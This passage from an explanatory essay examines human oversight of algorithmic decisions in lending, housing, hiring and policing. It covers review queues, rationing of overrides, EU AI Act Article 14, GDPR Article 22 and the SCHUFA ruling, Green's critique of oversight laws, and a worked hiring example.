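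Either option can burden some groups more than others, because models are often less certain about groups with fewer records in the training data. Suppose a bank makes automatic decisions the same day, but a review takes ten days. It has 9,000 applicants from a majority group and 1,000 from a minority. Using the same confidence threshold for both, it sends 5% of majority applications (450) and 15% of minority applications (150) to reviewers. The minority makes up 10% of applicants but 25% of the review queue, and its members wait 1.5 days on average, compared with half a day for the majority.

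Applicants in the queue also depend more on which loan officer they get. If the model's confidence is miscalculated for the minority group, engineers can correct it and shorten the queue. If the model's predictions really are less reliable for these applicants, automatic decisions would be quicker but contain more mistakes. Friction avoids the delay only if flagged applications don't join the same queue. A defendant awaiting a bail decision could spend more days in jail because of the delay.

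### When unusual cases arrive together

The number of referrals can rise suddenly. If a system receives 10,000 cases a day and refers 2% of them, its staff must review 200. At 12 minutes each, that takes 40 hours, or a full day for five people. Suppose an economic shock then changes many applicants' incomes at once, and 20% of cases become unusual. The same five people now receive 2,000 cases a day, which would take 50 people to review properly.

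If the reviewers tried to review every case, they would have 72 seconds for each. If they kept to 12 minutes per case, the backlog would grow by 1,800 cases a day and reach 9,000 after five days. It would not shrink after the shock passed, because the team can only just keep up with its normal 200 cases a day. A sixth reviewer hired at that point would need 225 working days to clear it.

The bank could instead lower the confidence threshold until only 200 cases a day qualified for review. But the model would then decide the other 1,800 unusual cases on its own, just when it was least reliable.

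Lykouris and Weng argue that research on deferral has neglected this kind of congestion. Most of it assumes that a person answers immediately, but on a real platform the numbers of posts and available reviewers vary. The algorithm also learns from reviewers' decisions, so a long queue delays the retraining that would reduce referrals.

A surge may be easier to handle if the unusual cases have something in common. If 1,500 of the 2,000 applicants are on the same emergency wage scheme, a senior analyst could study a few dozen of them, decide how the bank should treat payments from the scheme, and have the system apply that decision to the rest. This resembles how Facebook's moderators debated the breastfeeding pictures. This approach works only if the cases are alike in the ways that matter, which the analyst would have to check.

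### Rationing exceptions

Even without a surge, officials usually can't make every exception they want, because places are limited or managers object. Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026) studied how a caseworker should ration a fixed number of overrides in *Budgeting Discretion*. In their mathematical model, the default rule gives each place in a housing programme to the neediest household. An override gives the place to another household that would benefit more, and the gain is the difference in benefit. The caseworker should use an override only if the gain is at least the expected value of saving the override for later.

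In the simplest version, a caseworker has one override and two days on which to use it. The caseworker has no reason to save it on the last day, so saving it on the first day is worth the average gain they can expect from using it on the second. The table shows two hypothetical agencies with the same average gain.

| Agency | Possible gains on any day | Average gain | Gains worth taking on the first day |
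|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 (50% chance), 2 (40%), 20 (10%) | 2.8 | 20 only |
| B | 0 (50% chance), 5.6 (50%) | 2.8 | 5.6 |

The caseworker at agency A should turn down a gain of 2 on the first day because a much more valuable case might come along, while the caseworker at agency B has no such case to wait for. Pokharel and colleagues prove that, for many common distributions, multiplying every gain by the same amount doesn't change how often the caseworker should override. That depends on how rare the exceptional gains are and how large they are relative to the others. An agency that occasionally sees a family in immediate danger should therefore keep some overrides in reserve.

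This is a sensible way to get the most benefit from limited discretion, but it is hard on the household at agency A whose gain was only 2. The caseworker agrees that this household would benefit more than the neediest one but still turns it down, to save the exception for someone who may never arrive. The rule also requires the caseworker to estimate the gain from each exception, which is hardest when the case is novel.

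Pokharel and colleagues compared their theory with records of homeless services in St. Louis from 2008 to 2014. Caseworkers there placed households in either emergency shelters or transitional housing, which was scarcer and offered more support. The caseworkers had no formula to override, so the researchers reconstructed the caseworkers' usual practice with a small decision tree and counted each departure from it as an override. Some of these departures may be cases where the tree poorly described what caseworkers normally did.

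Caseworkers sometimes sent a household to a shelter when the tree predicted transitional housing. The odds of this were about 5% lower for each additional household that had left transitional housing in the previous week. This fits the theory, since exceptions are easier to accommodate when places are free, but it would also fit almost any account of scarcity. The odds of an override were also 24% higher on Mondays than from Tuesday to Friday. Caseworkers might have been using up their overrides early in the week, or harder cases might have built up over the weekend. The records don't show which households benefited from being treated as exceptions.

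## Laws that require human oversight

A bank or housing agency can usually choose which cases its staff review, but some laws now require human oversight when an algorithm's decisions could seriously affect someone's life. The most detailed of these laws is the European Union's AI Act, whose Article 14 applies to "high-risk" systems. These include certain systems used in employment, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement, according to *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin.

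### What a reviewer must be able to do

Article 14 requires the provider, the company that develops the system, to supply it in a form that enables reviewers to do five things, as far as is "appropriate and proportionate". It does not directly order the reviewers to do anything. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text as it stood in July 2026.

Reviewers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, and to monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour. The hotline workers in Allegheny County seem to have corrected many wrong scores without noticing the database fault that caused them.

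Human overseers must be able to stay aware of automation bias. This is a modest requirement, because someone can know about a bias and still have it. A warning seems to have made little difference in the Commission's own hiring experiment.

The people overseeing a system must be able to interpret its output correctly. Virginia's sentencing score, for example, ranks offenders but does not give a probability, so a judge who took 30 points to mean a 30% chance of reoffending would misread it.

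Human overseers must be able to disregard, override or reverse a system's output "in any particular situation", or decide not to use the system at all. American judges already have this power over risk scores, and most judges in the mid-Atlantic city used it badly.

Finally, they must be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar. This clearly makes sense for a machine that could injure somebody. For software that ranks job applicants, interrupting the system presumably means suspending the ranking until somebody has checked it.

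Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve every decision. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as using facial recognition to pick someone out of a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This rule does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum if it would be disproportionate under EU or national law.

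### Who is responsible, and from when

The Act divides responsibility for oversight between the provider and the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. *Deployer obligations*, from the Austrian regulator RTR, explains that the provider has to build in the basic tools for oversight and the deployer has to choose the people who carry it out. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, those people must have the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

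This division can leave a reviewer without important information. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, consider a company that builds hiring software on another company's language model. The software company must comply with the Act, but it may be unable to learn enough about the model to explain its limits. An employer that buys the software then knows even less. Several of the researchers work at an Italian bank. Their analysis uses a hypothetical system, so it doesn't show how often the problem occurs.

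None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026 for most of the uses discussed here, but amendments known as the Digital Omnibus came into force six days earlier and postponed them. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, the date is 2 August 2028. Certain systems used by public authorities have until 2 August 2030, according to FEDIL's *AI Act update*.

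### When a score already counts as the decision

The EU's older General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's consent.

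The word "solely" is hard to apply when a bank employee clicks "reject" whenever the computer recommends it, because a person has technically made the decision. The EU Court of Justice dealt with a version of this problem in a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders, who decide whether to grant a loan.

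Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) explain the Court's test in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*. The score itself counts as an automated decision if the final decision was decisively based on it, even if an employee had real power to decide otherwise. Without this rule, the agency could have said that it only supplied a number, and the bank could have said that a person decided.

The ruling also means that an organisation could comply with Article 14 and still break Article 22. Its reviewers might have good training, a clear display and a working override button, yet base nearly every decision on the score. Laux and Ruschemeier add that the AI Act probably doesn't cover SCHUFA's own scoring system, because it doesn't meet the Act's definition of AI.

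California took a similar approach to employment on 30 September 2026, when the governor signed a law against letting AI alone decide to fire a worker. The effect of any such restriction depends on how much a manager must do before the decision no longer counts as made by AI alone.

### Green's survey of oversight policies

Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, bills, official guidelines and other documents from around the world and sorted them by what they emphasised.

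| Approach | Documents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict decisions made solely by algorithms | 20 | Article 22 of the GDPR |
| Stress that people keep their discretion | 14 | The Wisconsin court's ruling on COMPAS |
| Require "meaningful" human involvement | 7 | Washington State's law on facial recognition |

Green thought agencies could easily avoid the restrictions on solely automated decisions by adding a person who approved everything. The SCHUFA ruling a year later made this harder in the EU, but it doesn't affect his other point, that most of the controversial public systems already had a person making the final decision.

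His main objection to relying on discretion is that people use it badly. Police officers in London who checked facial recognition matches judged three times as many to be correct as actually were. American judges often detained people who were recommended for release based on their risk scores. People who see a risk score also tend to give risk more weight relative to the other factors they should consider, often without realising it.

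The documents that call for meaningful involvement generally expect reviewers to be able to understand the algorithm, disagree with it and consider all the relevant information, but none defines "meaningful". Green cites experiments in which explanations made people trust an algorithm more even when it was wrong, and others in which automation bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to check.

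He also points to an older problem, which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983 as one of the "ironies of automation". Organisations automate a task because the machine does it better than their staff, then ask the same staff to check the machine, even though judging whether a prediction is right can be harder than making one.

Green's conclusion that people can't reliably oversee algorithms is too broad. He acknowledged the Allegheny study, in which workers resisted wrong scores, but treated it as an exception. The later child protection trials and the Wisconsin bail trial also count against his conclusion, though the bail results from the mid-Atlantic city support it. The evidence as a whole justifies his narrower claim that nobody should assume oversight works until someone has tested it.

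### Why an agreement rate is a poor test

Some official guidance treats a decision as solely automated if reviewers agree with the algorithm too often. However, reviewers may agree often either because they approve everything without reading it or because the algorithm is usually right.

Suppose an algorithm gets 950 of 1,000 yes-or-no decisions right. A perfect reviewer would override only the 50 wrong ones, or 5%. If a regulator expected a 20% override rate, reviewers would have to override 200 decisions, at least 150 of them correct. Green argues more generally that if an agency trusts an algorithm so little that it expects frequent overrides, it should improve the algorithm or stop using it.

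A better test would mix known errors in with the ordinary cases. If reviewers catch 40 of 50 planted errors and overturn only ten of 950 correct decisions, their 95% agreement rate is no cause for concern. The same rate would be alarming if they caught only two of the planted errors.

### False security and misplaced blame

Green also argues that oversight rules make bad algorithms easier to adopt, because an agency can answer complaints about accuracy by saying that a person makes the final decision. He thinks the Wisconsin Supreme Court did this in *Loomis* when it allowed judges to consider a COMPAS score but not to let it determine the sentence. There is no reason to use the score unless it sometimes changes a sentence, and in that case the court should have asked whether it was good enough.

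Oversight can also shift the blame to the person with the least control over the system. Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The companies behind the technology blamed the officers, and so did the police chief, who said, "it wasn't facial recognition that failed." The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet according to Green, the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and the department's leaders had chosen to use it.

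The officers did investigate badly, so blaming them was partly fair. But when a system is wrong 96 times in 100, an officer has to reject 24 matches for every correct one. An agency that buys such a system should expect officers to accept some of the wrong matches.

### Making the agency prove its case first

Green proposes requiring agencies to justify an algorithm in writing before using it for high-stakes decisions. An agency would first check whether society should ban the use outright, as he believes it should ban police facial recognition. The agency would then consider how much discretion the decision needs and how much the algorithm can be trusted, given the stakes.

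| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm used only where research shows a benefit | Only people |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm used only where research shows a benefit |

Virginia's sentencing score would probably belong in the top right cell, because it predicted poorly and sentencing needs a good deal of discretion.

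If the agency wanted people and an algorithm to work together, it would have to test the combination as well as the algorithm. Green suggests running experiments with members of the public, then with the officials who would use the system, and continuing to monitor the system after it is introduced. The agency would publish its report and could not start using the algorithm until the public or an elected body approved it. One of his models is an ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which since 2018 has required city departments to get the council's approval before using surveillance technology.

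The greatest strength of this proposal is that it would put responsibility on the people who choose the system. But preliminary experiments can't measure some of the most important outcomes. The best evidence from the Colorado trial came from hospital records, which exist only because real teams used the score on real reports. An elected body could allow for this by approving a limited randomised trial first and deciding on wider use after seeing the results.

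The proposal also holds algorithms to a standard that existing practice doesn't have to meet. When the evidence is unclear, Green would usually leave the decision to people alone, but nobody has to prove that unaided judges decide well. In a court where they decide badly, banning an imperfect score could do more harm than allowing it. Public approval doesn't solve this problem either, since a council can approve a useless tool or reject a good one.

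### Whether the law can require unbiased reviewers

Laux and Ruschemeier believe Article 14 of the EU AI Act is the first provision in EU law to name a cognitive bias, automation bias. They question whether making reviewers aware of it is enough. They argue that, because the Act requires oversight to be effective, providers should have to reduce the bias as well as warn people about it. They think deployers should share this duty. Providers can design a better interface, but deployers control reviewers' workload, training and working conditions, which also affect the bias.

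Proving a breach would be difficult. One mistaken approval shows very little, because a careful reviewer can make the same mistake. A court would need evidence from many decisions, or an expert who could examine the conditions in which people made them. Time stamps might help. If a reviewer approved 40 long files in ten minutes, an expert could reasonably conclude that the reviewer hadn't read them.

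It can also be unclear which decision was right. In one of Laux and Ruschemeier's examples, a hiring system selects three of ten women and four of ten men. The women's selection rate is 75% of the men's, below the provider's 80% minimum for fairness. But selecting one more woman would have made the rates equal. A reviewer would have to consider discrimination law and the individual applications, and two competent reviewers might disagree.

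The Act also does not mention the opposite of automation bias, which is distrusting an algorithm that is right. A provider worried about automation bias could show so many warnings that users wrongly override the algorithm more often. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the lawmakers may have preferred human errors to errors made by following a machine. They recommend that the technical standards for the Act refer to current research on all the relevant biases. This would let the requirements change as the evidence improves, although researchers have not yet found a reliable way to correct these biases.

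### Oversight by more than one person

Green was writing about a person who reviews individual decisions as the algorithm makes them. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), including Laux, argue that effective oversight often needs several people working on different timescales.

The hiring example is a system that transcribes video interviews and gives each applicant a score from 0 to 100. It makes more transcription errors when the sound is poor, especially for people whose first language isn't English, and those errors can lower their scores. A hiring manager can watch one interview, notice the bad sound and ignore the score. A technician can compare scores across hundreds of applicants and find that one group scores lower. A compliance officer can then decide whether the difference is unfair and stop the system if necessary.

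This answers part of Green's criticism, because it doesn't rely on the hiring manager to notice a pattern that appears only in the combined results. Gaube and colleagues also distinguish between seeing a problem and being able to act on it. Reviewers need the right information and have to notice and interpret it correctly, but they also need the authority, the skill and a practical way to intervene.

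The framework was tested by using it to describe oversight in hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, this showed that two overseers might each leave a problem to the other. That is useful for planning, but it doesn't show that organisations using the framework make fewer mistakes. Adding people can make it harder to assign blame if nobody knows who was supposed to act.

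### The claim to be heard

There are also reasons other than accuracy to want a human decision. In *Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops* (2020), Reuben Binns defends individual justice, the idea that officials should assess each case on its own merits instead of generalising from earlier ones. Binns argues that only human judgement can provide this. Even a very accurate learned model would not, because it works by generalising from earlier cases.

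On this view, a parent accused of neglect in a hotline report should be able to explain what happened, even if the explanation rarely changes the outcome. The GDPR partly provides for this. When a company makes an automated decision under the exceptions for contracts or consent, the person affected can ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Green objects that this puts the burden on people who have already been harmed, many of whom won't know how to use the right.

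Human involvement doesn't guarantee individual justice, because people generalise too. A judge might, for example, be lenient to everyone under 23. Binns's argument therefore supports giving people a proper hearing, but not a law that merely requires an official to sign the decision.

A less accurate decision may also harm someone else. If a worker believes a parent's false explanation and closes the case, the child suffers. One compromise is to let people add facts and challenge the reasons in every case, but use evidence about accuracy to decide how freely officials may depart from the score.

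### Two minutes per file

Suppose an employer uses a high-risk system to accept or reject job applications, and a reviewer checks every decision. The reviewer has two minutes per file, or 240 files in an eight-hour day. The employer also sets a target of agreeing with the system at least 95% of the time, so a reviewer who overrides more than 12 decisions a day misses it.

| What Article 14 says a reviewer must be able to do | Could this reviewer do it? |
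|---|---|
| Understand the system's limits and monitor it | Only partly: training could explain the limits, but separate files won't reveal most patterns |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Yes, though the target rewards giving in to it |
| Interpret the output | Yes, if the output is simple and the reviewer doesn't need to check other records |
| Disregard or override it in any particular situation | Not without missing the target once the 12 overrides have gone |
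| Stop the system | Only if the employer gives the reviewer that authority |

The two-minute limit is about four times as long as recruiters typically spend on a résumé. It may be enough time to notice that the system has misread a date, but not to call a former employer or find out why an applicant left a job.

The target does more obvious damage. If the system gets 24 of the 240 files wrong, a reviewer who spots every error can correct only 12 and still meet the target. Gaube and colleagues warn about productivity targets that reward people for quickly accepting an AI's output, and this target also discourages the reviewer from looking for a thirteenth mistake.

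The provider might have done everything Article 14 requires, including supplying a working override button. The employer would more likely have broken the law, because Article 26 requires it to give reviewers the necessary authority and support. An applicant could also cite the target to argue, under the *SCHUFA* test, that the employer had based the rejection decisively on the system's output. A 95% agreement rate alone would be weaker evidence, because a reviewer who was free to disagree might agree that often with an accurate system.

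The employer could remove the target and have the system refer only 30 files a day, which would give the reviewer 16 minutes for each. But the reviewer would then miss any mistakes the system made with high confidence. To catch some of those, the reviewer could also decide a random sample of the other files before seeing the system's answer. Neither change would give applicants a hearing, because none of the five abilities in Article 14 involves speaking to the applicant.
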